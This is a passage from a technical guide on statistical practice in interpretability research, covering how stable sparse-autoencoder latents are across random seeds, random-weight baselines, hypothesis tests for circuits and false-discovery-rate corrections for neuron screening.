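A2 and A3 both have B2 as their nearest neighbour, but a one-to-one assignment can give B2 to only one of them. Pairing A2 with B2 leaves A3 with B3, for a total of 0.95 + 0.75 + 0.30 = 2.00. Pairing A2 with B3 and A3 with B2 gives 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.74 = 2.41, the highest possible total. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds the pairing with the highest total for dictionaries with thousands of latents.

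The researcher then chooses a cutoff and counts the pairs above it. At 0.70 the two SAEs share all three latents, at 0.73 they share two, and at 0.80 they share one. The average cosine of the matched pairs is 0.80 regardless of the cutoff. A paper that reports a shared percentage therefore needs to give the cutoff, and preferably the percentage at several cutoffs.

Whether the matching is one-to-one matters less in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues let several latents share a nearest neighbour, then repeated the analysis with one-to-one matching. The two sets of matched latents were nearly the same, with a Jaccard index of 0.98.

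### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose used a stricter definition of a shared latent. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched latents between the SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

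"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares two SAEs trained with different random seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Each SAE had 32,768 latents, and only 42% of them were shared. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The two comparisons differ in both model and dictionary size, so they don't show which of these lowered the overlap.

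Training seven more SAEs on Pythia recovered some of the missing latents, but about 35% of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched latents looked interpretable. One was described as responding to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and this description scored 0.87 out of 1 in an automatic test. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of words, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10. A clear label therefore does not show that a latent will reappear with a new seed.

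Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 latents each. For each latent, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. A latent that reappeared in 76 of them has an estimated reappearance probability of 76/95, or 0.80. The average probability was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About half reappeared in at least 95% of the SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

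Longer training reduced the share of latents that reappeared in almost no other SAE, but only up to a point. After 10 billion tokens, the share was still about 8%.

### ReLU and TopK

The overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds also depends on the type of SAE. The standard type, trained with a sparsity penalty, is often called a ReLU SAE. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at the same level of sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same ordering, and also measured how much of the variation in the activations each SAE reproduced.

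| SAE type | Latents active at once | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of SAEs | Latents in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

With about 60 active latents, the ReLU SAE is far more stable than the TopK SAE but explains less of the variance. The lower explained variance doesn't account for the whole difference in stability. The SAEs in the second ReLU row and the first TopK row explain nearly the same variance, and the ReLU SAE is still more stable, although it has almost three times as many active latents. JumpReLU explains as much variance as the best TopK result, with a third as many unstable latents.

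Summary scores such as variance explained can also stay constant while the latents change. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* compared two seeds for each of three ways of training ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 small. For all three, the number of active latents and the damage to the model's predictions hardly differed between seeds. But when the SAE was trained only to preserve the model's final output, and not to reproduce the activations, the two seeds gave quite different latents. Apparently, many dictionaries can produce the same output through different paths in the later layers.

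### Unstable latents and stable subspaces

A latent that rarely reappears may be noise, or it may be one of several ways to describe something real. Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable latents mattered by setting groups of them to zero. Stable latents activate more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%, so they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token prediction.

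These are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that activates on one token in 500 can't change them much. An unstable latent could still matter on the few texts where it is active, and a case study may be about those texts.

The automatic descriptions of the two groups also differed. Among latents with reasonably accurate descriptions, 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones had descriptions containing the word "substring". The word "phrase" appeared for 4% of the unstable latents and 32% of the stable ones. So an unstable latent is more likely to respond to a string of letters, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, and a stable one to an expression such as "no longer".

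Gerasimov and colleagues then asked whether the unstable latents of different SAEs occupy the same region of activation space. Two dictionaries can describe the same region without sharing any direction. In four dimensions, one SAE might use the four axes, while another uses

½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1) and ½(1, −1, −1, 1).

Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair passes a cutoff of 0.7, yet both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

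In GPT-2 small, the main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable latents accounted for another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as for its own. Some of this overlap would be expected by chance because the subspace is large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the full 768. A random subspace with 59% of the dimensions would capture, on average, 59% of a vector's squared length.

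In a second test, which gives better evidence, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. It worked almost as well on an SAE it had not seen, so unstable latents do tend to lie in a particular part of the space, and that part is much the same for each seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues used an artificial dataset to show how this could happen. It had 80 directions spread through 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs trained on it recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, although the learned latents still clustered around the right plane. They caution that this shows a possible cause of instability and does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model has that cause.

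### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Changing the dictionary size also changes which latents an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one to see which supplied information the smaller one lacked. According to Lin and Liu's summary, about a third of the latents did.

Leask and colleagues found that many of the larger SAE's other latents were combinations of more basic directions, which they identified by training a second SAE on the larger SAE's decoder directions. This second SAE had 2,304 latents and learned directions similar to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072. A small SAE might therefore have a latent for "repeated name" where a large one has a latent for "repeated first name at the start of a clause", without either latent being an error.

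It is not clear whether larger dictionaries are less stable across seeds. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as the number of latents rose. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the number of latents from 16,384 to 65,536, the unstable share fell from 22% to 9% in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, but rose from 6% to 47% in layer 7 of a version of Pythia 160M. Stability across seeds at one dictionary size therefore doesn't reliably predict stability at another.

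### Should consistency be a standard?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that papers should routinely report how well latents match across training runs. They pair latents one-to-one between runs and average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M and conclude that high consistency is achievable.

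That result differs from the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, partly because the two studies used different measures. An average of 0.80 can occur with many different percentages of shared latents, as the three-latent example shows. Song and colleagues also used half as many latents, read the activations from a different place in the model, and picked the settings that gave the highest consistency in three runs, so their 0.80 is a best case.

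Song and colleagues also ranked TopK above ReLU, the reverse of the ranking in the other two studies. Their ReLU SAEs had many latents that hardly ever activated, which lowered the average. Rare latents also matched their partners less closely in the TopK SAEs, where the average cosine was 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common. The ranking may therefore depend on how well each team kept rare latents in use.

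They support their case with a theorem that two SAEs must learn the same dictionary if each activates exactly k latents, reconstructs the activations without error and never gives two different combinations of latents the same output. The data must also contain a suitable set of k × C(n, k)² examples, where n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For an artificial test with 16 latents and 3 active, that is 3 × 560², or 940,800 examples. TopK SAEs recovered the true directions almost perfectly from 50,000, so fewer examples than the theorem requires can be enough. But for a real SAE with 16,384 latents and 64 active, no dataset could be large enough to meet the requirement, and the SAE would not reconstruct without error anyway.

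Consistency between runs is also different from correctness. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents to learn 80 true directions, it recovered the true directions well (0.95), but two runs agreed less with each other (0.77) because each had several good candidates for the same direction and they used different ones.

Paulo and Belrose suggested treating an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, but not necessarily the only one. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is more useful if its parts are stable, because researchers could then reuse each other's labels. They accept a single run for exploration. Their case is persuasive for a paper that names individual latents. It is weaker for comparing types of SAE, because a researcher could raise the stability score by switching to an SAE that explains less of the model. Two SAEs that divide the same plane differently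 would also count as a failure under this score. Song and colleagues list measures of agreement between subspaces as future work.

Pooling the latents of several SAEs may avoid the trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues combined dictionaries from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 latents most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained about as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and was more stable, but the method requires training extra SAEs.

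### Claims about one named latent

Suppose a researcher retrains the SAE to check the "repeated name" latent from the Mary-and-John example. Each of the several possible outcomes supports a different claim.

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A close match in nearly every SAE | SAEs trained this way on this model reliably learn a "repeated name" direction |
| No close match, but a few latents in each other SAE combine to give the same direction | The model's activations vary within this subspace, and "repeated name" is one way to divide it |
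| No close match or simple combination | This particular dictionary contains such a latent |
| Matches only in larger dictionaries | The latent exists at this level of detail |

The word "few" in the second row matters because a dictionary of 16,384 directions can produce any point in a 768-dimensional space if it uses enough of them. The researcher should therefore check that a random direction needs many more.

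None of these results shows that the model uses the direction. Showing that requires an intervention, whose result doesn't depend on the seed. If removing the latent's direction from the activations changes the answer from "Mary" to "John", it does so whether or not another SAE would have found that direction. The seed matters for the further claim that the direction is one of the model's natural parts.

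Few researchers can train 96 SAEs for one latent. With five, a latent found in one has four chances to reappear. If it reappears in all four, its true probability of reappearing could be as low as 0.025^(1/4), or 40%. If it reappears in none, the probability could be as high as 60%. Five SAEs can distinguish latents that almost always reappear from those that rarely do, but can't rank the latents in between. The researcher can report how many times the latent reappeared, along with the four cosines, so that readers can apply their own cutoff.

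Downloaded SAEs also need to be checked for shared seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. An earlier study used that collection to match latents between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

### Retraining the model

Researchers can't use cosine similarity to match latents between two separately trained models, because each model develops its own coordinates. As with attention heads, they have to compare what the latents do, for example by checking whether two latents activate on the same words of the same text.

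The main public resource for this is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which adds nine more copies of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the originals, this makes 50 training runs, each with 154 saved checkpoints. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the way the text is divided into batches, so a difference between two runs could come from either or both.

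The suite has few equivalents. Van der Wal and colleagues list 25 training runs of BERT, 20 of which include only the final weights, and ten runs of GPT-2 across two sizes. Another group trained ten models with the Llama 2 7B architecture but has not released them.

Models of the same size trained with different seeds had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests but often gave different answers. Their chance-corrected agreement settled at a kappa of about 0.5. This affects circuit studies that keep only the prompts a model answers correctly, because the set of prompts would change with the seed.

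Two of the ten largest models were outliers. Their loss jumped during training, and their final accuracy was unusual for their size. Two out of ten is consistent with a true outlier rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. A researcher with only one copy could not have told that it was an outlier.

### Same size, same sign, or neither

*Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) shows how to report a mechanism when there are only two seeds. Kim built language models with two separate stacks of layers. The "state" stack stores information about the text so far, and the "prediction" stack reads it to predict the next token. Attention heads in the state stack record which token came before each position, and heads in the prediction stack use that record to continue repeated phrases.

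Kim trained each main model with two random seeds and counted an effect as replicated in size if both seeds gave the same sign and the larger effect was at most 1.5 times the smaller. The examples below come from models with 12 layers in each stack. The first two are increases in the model's loss, its average prediction error. In the first row, the loss covers only tokens that the model could have copied from a repeated phrase earlier in the text.

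| Outcome | Intervention | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign and similar size | Disable the three main previous-token heads | 0.150 | 0.124 |
| Same sign only | Remove the top layer of the state stack | 2.26 | 0.56 |
| Not replicated | Test whether those heads matter more for copying than random heads do | Failed | Passed |

Kim bases the main claims about attention heads and reading distance on effects in the first row's category, and uses effects that replicated only in sign as evidence of direction. Two larger models, with 327 million parameters, showed the same division of labour between the stacks. The damage from removing the top state layer differed about fourfold between their seeds, as it had in the smaller models.

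The rule is easy to apply, but passing it is weak evidence. If an effect's standard deviation across seeds were half its mean, two seeds would still land within a factor of 1.5 of each other about 42% of the time. If the effect were pure noise, it would have the same sign in both seeds half the time. With so few runs, a t-interval is too wide to help. For the first row of the table, it would run from −0.03 to 0.30, even though the two values nearly agree.

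A failure can also be less serious than it looks. In the last row, Kim compared the three heads with 100 random draws of three other heads. Four draws damaged copying at least as much as the original three heads in seed 1, and none did in seed 2. After correction for multiple tests, only the seed 2 result was significant, but 4 and 0 out of 100 are hardly contradictory. Readers can see this only because Kim published the values for each seed.

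### When retraining is unaffordable

Authors with a single training run can name the exact model in the claim, state that they tested only one run, and give intervals only for what varied. For the invented latent, the claim might read, "In the released GPT-2 small, a 'repeated name' direction reappeared in all four retrained SAEs (cosine at least 0.7). We tested one training run of the model."

Checkpoints from one run don't count as extra seeds, because they share their starting weights and data order. Another company's model doesn't either, since it differs in much more than its seed. Both can still be informative if the paper describes them accurately.

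A small set of models trained with different seeds can supply part of the missing evidence. A researcher who finds a mechanism in a large model could look for it in the ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters and report the sign and size of the effect in each. If all ten have the mechanism, the chance that another such model has it is probably at least 69%. That figure applies only to Pythia models of that size, so the researcher should report it alongside the large model's result and not use it to widen or narrow that result's interval. If only six of the ten have the mechanism, the researcher has good reason not to write that "language models" work this way.

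## Comparing the result with random baselines

A confidence interval can be narrow even when the result does not reflect anything the model has learned, because a method can return the same plausible answer every time for other reasons. Suppose a probe reads the sentiment of film reviews from a language model's activations with 70% accuracy, plus or minus one percentage point. If the same probe also gets 70% on a copy of the model with random weights, the interval is correct, but the model's training contributed nothing to the result. Detecting this requires a null baseline, such as the random copy.

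### The dead salmon

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain where activity seemed to track the photographs. The analysis tested many small volumes of brain separately, and the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests, so some volumes passed by chance.

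In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) collect reports of probes, SAEs and circuit searches producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They also ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than guessing.

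The comparison with the salmon is only partly right. Some of the salmon's correlations may be due to chance, and a correction for multiple tests would remove those. The probe's success is probably not due to chance, because even a random BERT turns different words into different activations, which lets a probe learn to recognise "awful". More data would only strengthen the evidence for this result.

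Méloux and colleagues also think the problem in AI is more fundamental than a missing correction. They attribute it to non-identifiability, and add that a spurious explanation is more likely to fit when there are more candidates.

They propose treating an explanation as a statistical hypothesis, estimated from data and reported with its uncertainty. The researcher first sets the questions the explanation should answer (such as how the logit difference changes when each head is disabled), the kind of explanation allowed (such as circuits of up to 20 edges), and a measure of error. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. If quite different explanations tie for lowest, the task has no single answer and the reported uncertainty should be large. They call this framework tentative, and it leaves the choice of questions to the researcher.

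Their test against random models is easier to put to use. The researcher applies the same method to the trained model and to B randomised copies, then calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained model) / (B + 1).

If 2 of 99 random copies match the trained model's score, p is 3/100, or 0.03.

Méloux and colleagues compared trained models with random copies on three probing tasks, using 20 copies for each. For sentiment in BERT, every layer of the trained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable from them. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of named places from Pythia 160M, using random copies that kept the trained word embeddings. The last layers of the trained model beat these copies by about 25 standard deviations.

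The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT has learned nothing about sentiment. With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer is not significant at the 0.05 level if even one copy matches it. After a Bonferroni correction for testing 12 layers, no layer could be significant with fewer than 239 copies. Each probe also fit 768 weights to about 900 reviews, and a larger sample might have shown a difference between the trained and random models. The trained model's advantage was already growing in the later layers.

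### What each baseline rules out

Lan and colleagues recommend running a method on random models, scrambled labels or shuffled weights, and checking that the result gets worse. These baselines and two others each keep different parts of the experiment fixed, so beating one rules out a particular explanation for the result.

| Baseline | What stays the same | Explanation ruled out by clearly beating it |
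|---|---|---|
| Randomly initialised model | Architecture and text | The text and architecture produce the result without any training |
| Shuffled weights | Architecture, text and the size of the trained weights | The scale of the weights is enough |
| Shuffled labels | Trained model and its activations | The analysis is fitting noise, for example by choosing the best neuron and scoring it on the same data |
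| Random directions of equal norm | Trained model and the strength of the intervention | Any push of that strength would have the same effect |
| Random circuits of equal size | Trained model and the number of edges | Any subset of that size would do as well |

Suppose adding a "John" direction of length 10 to GPT-2 small's activations changes the answer from "Mary" to "John" in 30% of sentences. The researcher then adds 100 random directions of the same length, one at a time, and 20 of them change at least 30% of the answers. The same formula gives p = 21/101, or about 0.21, so an effect this large is not unusual for a random direction.

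The researcher also has to choose which distribution to draw random directions from. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction drawn uniformly usually has little overlap with the high-variance ones. A fairer baseline draws directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

By 2018, researchers had found that probes could recover linguistic properties surprisingly well from networks with random weights. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. A control task for parts of speech gives each word a fixed random tag, so "table" might always count as an adverb. The model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words.

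Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on real tags and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe that scores 95% and 70% has a selectivity of 25 points and is better evidence about the model, despite its lower accuracy on real tags. Shuffling the labels separately for each occurrence would hide this difference, because a word such as "table" would have no consistent tag to memorise and both probes would score at chance on the control task.

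### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three randomised versions of each. The first version used the model's starting weights. The second replaced every weight with random noise with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, and the third did the same but kept the trained word embeddings. As a further control, they ran the trained model with a new random embedding for every occurrence of every word, which removed all usable information from the text.

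Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and scored automatic descriptions of them with the marked-words test that Chen later examined. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the control was near chance. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Measures of reconstruction were broadly similar for trained and randomised models. They repeated the experiment with five seeds only for the 70-million-parameter model, so the size of any gap in the largest model is uncertain.

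Models with redrawn weights resembled the trained models more closely than models with their original starting weights did, probably because training changes the size of the weights. A trained model's starting point alone may therefore be too weak a baseline.

Many of the latents from random models respond to a single token. Examples from Pythia 6.9B include latents for "small", "tasks" and "Fest", which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy,

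H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on each token. With base-2 logarithms, a latent that activates only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one divided equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models the average entropy rose from layer to layer. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

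An SAE can still find single-token latents in a model with random weights because text is already sparse, with only a few of the possible words or topics present at any point. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂). The directions have changed, but the same few z values describe the result, and an SAE can find them. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve this structure or also add to it.

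Commenters in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, mostly blamed the scoring. One would "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are much worse than those from real models. Another pointed out that the examples printed for random models were all single-token latents, and that a latent the commenter had found for position in the text would not appear in an SAE trained on a random model. The discussion also cites Anthropic's 2023 control on a one-layer model with random weights. It produced many single-token latents, and the researchers could make little sense of the others.

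These replies are compatible with the paper, which does not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. The finding counts against papers whose main evidence is a high average description score. It does not affect a claim about one latent if an intervention in the trained model supports that claim.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. In a "frozen decoder" SAE, the output directions stay at their random starting values and only the encoder learns. In a "frozen encoder" SAE, the input directions stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn. In a "soft-frozen decoder" SAE, the output directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

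The table gives averages over three seeds for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant latent, and guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers copy latent values from one city to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The edit should change which country the model places Paris in without changing which language it says Parisians speak, and the score is the average of the two success rates.

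| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Descriptions of latents scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, and no single baseline comes close to it on every measure.

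The soft-frozen SAE, which supplies most of the close matches, is also less random than its name suggests. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so it can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any direction that training pushes it towards, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions hardly ever have a cosine above 0.1. Soft-frozen directions can therefore do a lot of partial learning, even though Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that one has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given feature.

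The frozen encoder is a better test of the probing score because its latents respond to random directions. It still reached 0.638, because the procedure picks the best of its 73,728 latents and some of them will separate any two groups of texts fairly well. The appropriate baseline for the trained SAE's 0.721 is therefore roughly 0.64, not 0.5.

The causal editing score has a similar problem. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, because it always fails to change the country and always preserves the language. In Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This close match mainly shows that the trained SAE's edits hardly worked.

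Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the true directions.

They describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and not of SAEs, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. At about 12 hours of computing on one graphics processor for each SAE, three baselines with three seeds would take 108 hours. (Some benchmarks use deliberately degraded SAEs for a similar purpose.)

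Agreement between seeds also needs a baseline. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the closest match to any direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.14. That is far below the usual cutoff of 0.7, but it raises an average over all matched pairs. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares every stability score with the score for random dictionaries. With limited compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between seeds was still within 1.5% of the random level.

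### Testing circuits against random ones

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned common claims about circuits into five statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two are in small networks compiled from hand-written programs, so the correct circuit is known. Researchers had found the other four by hand: the indirect-object and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small, and an induction circuit and a docstring circuit in smaller models. The induction circuit continues a repeated phrase, and the docstring circuit completes the documentation of a Python function.

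| Test | Null hypothesis | Circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs | Both compiled circuits |
| Independence | With the circuit disabled, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Both compiled circuits, induction |
| Minimality | Removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing 90% of randomly added edges | Both compiled circuits, induction, docstring |
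| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits | All four found by hand |
| Partial necessity | Disabling the circuit does more damage than disabling a random one at most 90% of the time | All four against circuits from the rest of the model, all but docstring against circuits from the whole model |

In the equivalence, independence and minimality tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good. A circuit passes when the test does not reject that hypothesis, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a faulty circuit, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

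For sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit is no better than a random one, so passing requires evidence that it is better. With 100 random circuits, a candidate must beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level.

Random circuits of equal size are easy to outperform, because a small random circuit will usually miss most of the path needed for the task. Shi and colleagues made the test harder by using larger random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were still more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30%.

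The damage from disabling a circuit was a poor measure on its own. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a counterfactual sentence, disabling all of GPT-2 small did less damage than disabling only the indirect-object or greater-than circuit. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero.

To check whether the same search would also find a convincing circuit in an untrained network, the researcher has to run it on a model with random weights, because a comparison with random circuits doesn't test this. Méloux and colleagues cite exhaustive searches of small networks that found several incompatible explanations even when the weights were random.

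### Testing thousands of neurons

Screening neurons one at a time raises the same problem as patching all 144 heads, on a larger scale. If none of 10,000 neurons tracks the recipient's position in the sentence, about 500 will still pass a test at p < 0.05. If 700 pass, most of them could be false positives, and the p-values alone can't show which ones.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which here gives a cutoff of 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. Shi and colleagues used it when testing the edges of each circuit. The correction suits a claim that every selected part matters, but it misses too many real effects when the aim is to list candidates for further study.

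For such a list, the usual choice is a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. To hold the rate at 5% over m tests:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below this limit.
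4. Select every neuron up to and including that rank.

Here is the calculation for ten invented p-values.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | At or below the limit? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | No | No |
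| 8 | 0.300 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.550 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.820 | 0.050 | No | No |

The procedure selects five neurons. It includes the third, which misses its own limit, because a later one meets its limit. The researcher would have selected six neurons without correction and only two with Bonferroni.

Neurons in one model respond to the same sentences, so their scores are not independent. The expected number of false positives among 10,000 irrelevant neurons is still 500, but the actual number varies more from one set of sentences to another. If the neurons were independent, its standard deviation would be about 22. If they formed 100 groups of 100 identical neurons, the standard deviation would be about 218. One unlucky set of sentences can therefore produce a large group of neurons that all appear to have the same function.

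The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence, but not for every pattern of correlation. A stricter version from 2001, by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli, covers any dependence by dividing each limit by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. This sum is 2.9 for ten tests and 9.8 for 10,000. Dividing the limits in the table by 2.9 would leave only the first neuron.

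Shuffling the labels is a less wasteful remedy. The researcher shuffles the labels across sentences, recalculates every neuron's score and records the highest. After 1,000 shuffles, the 95th percentile of those highest scores becomes the cutoff for the real data. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations, so it preserves the correlations between neurons. If many sentences share a template, the shuffles must preserve that grouping too, or the cutoff will be too low.

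### Significance and size

A result can remain statistically significant after every correction and still be too small to matter. If a head shifts the logit difference by an average of 0.01 over a million independent sentences, with a standard deviation of 2.0, the shift is five standard errors from zero but changes the odds of "Mary" over "John" by only 1%. Similarly, Pythia's last layers beat the random models by 25 standard deviations in the place-name experiment, so random models would almost never do as well, but the trained model's predictions were only slightly better.

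Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs in 90 significance tests, 30 for each measure in the table of SAEs above, using three seeds per SAE. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests of variance explained, 21 of probing and 20 of causal editing. Chance would account for about 4 or 5 of these 71 results, so most of the gaps are real, even though the paper describes the frozen baselines as matching the trained ones. In Gemma 2 2B, a gap of 0.020 in causal editing was significant, while a larger gap of 0.057 in probing in Llama 3 8B was not, because the probing scores varied more between seeds.

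A non-significant gap does not show that two methods perform equally well. At layer 12 of Gemma, the trained SAE beat the frozen decoder in probing by 0.029, which was not significant, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. A gap of 0.08 would be more than a third of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

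## Comparing sparse autoencoders with SAEBench

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and frozen SAEs on reconstruction, probing and causal editing. Another team might have chosen other measures and ranked the same SAEs differently. People who design new kinds of SAE also choose their own measures. Until 2025, most of them reported how closely an SAE reconstructed the model's activations with a given number of active latents, then added whichever other tests they favoured.

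Good reconstruction does not show that the latents are useful. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out in *SAEBench* (2025) that an SAE with unlimited latents could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time. Such an SAE could just assign a separate latent to each activation without explaining any of them.

Feature absorption is a more realistic problem. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" latent and a "mammal" latent. But training rewards an SAE for activating few latents, so the SAE can learn to keep the "mammal" latent off whenever the "pig" latent is on. The reconstruction is just as good, but the "mammal" latent now stands for "mammal except pig".

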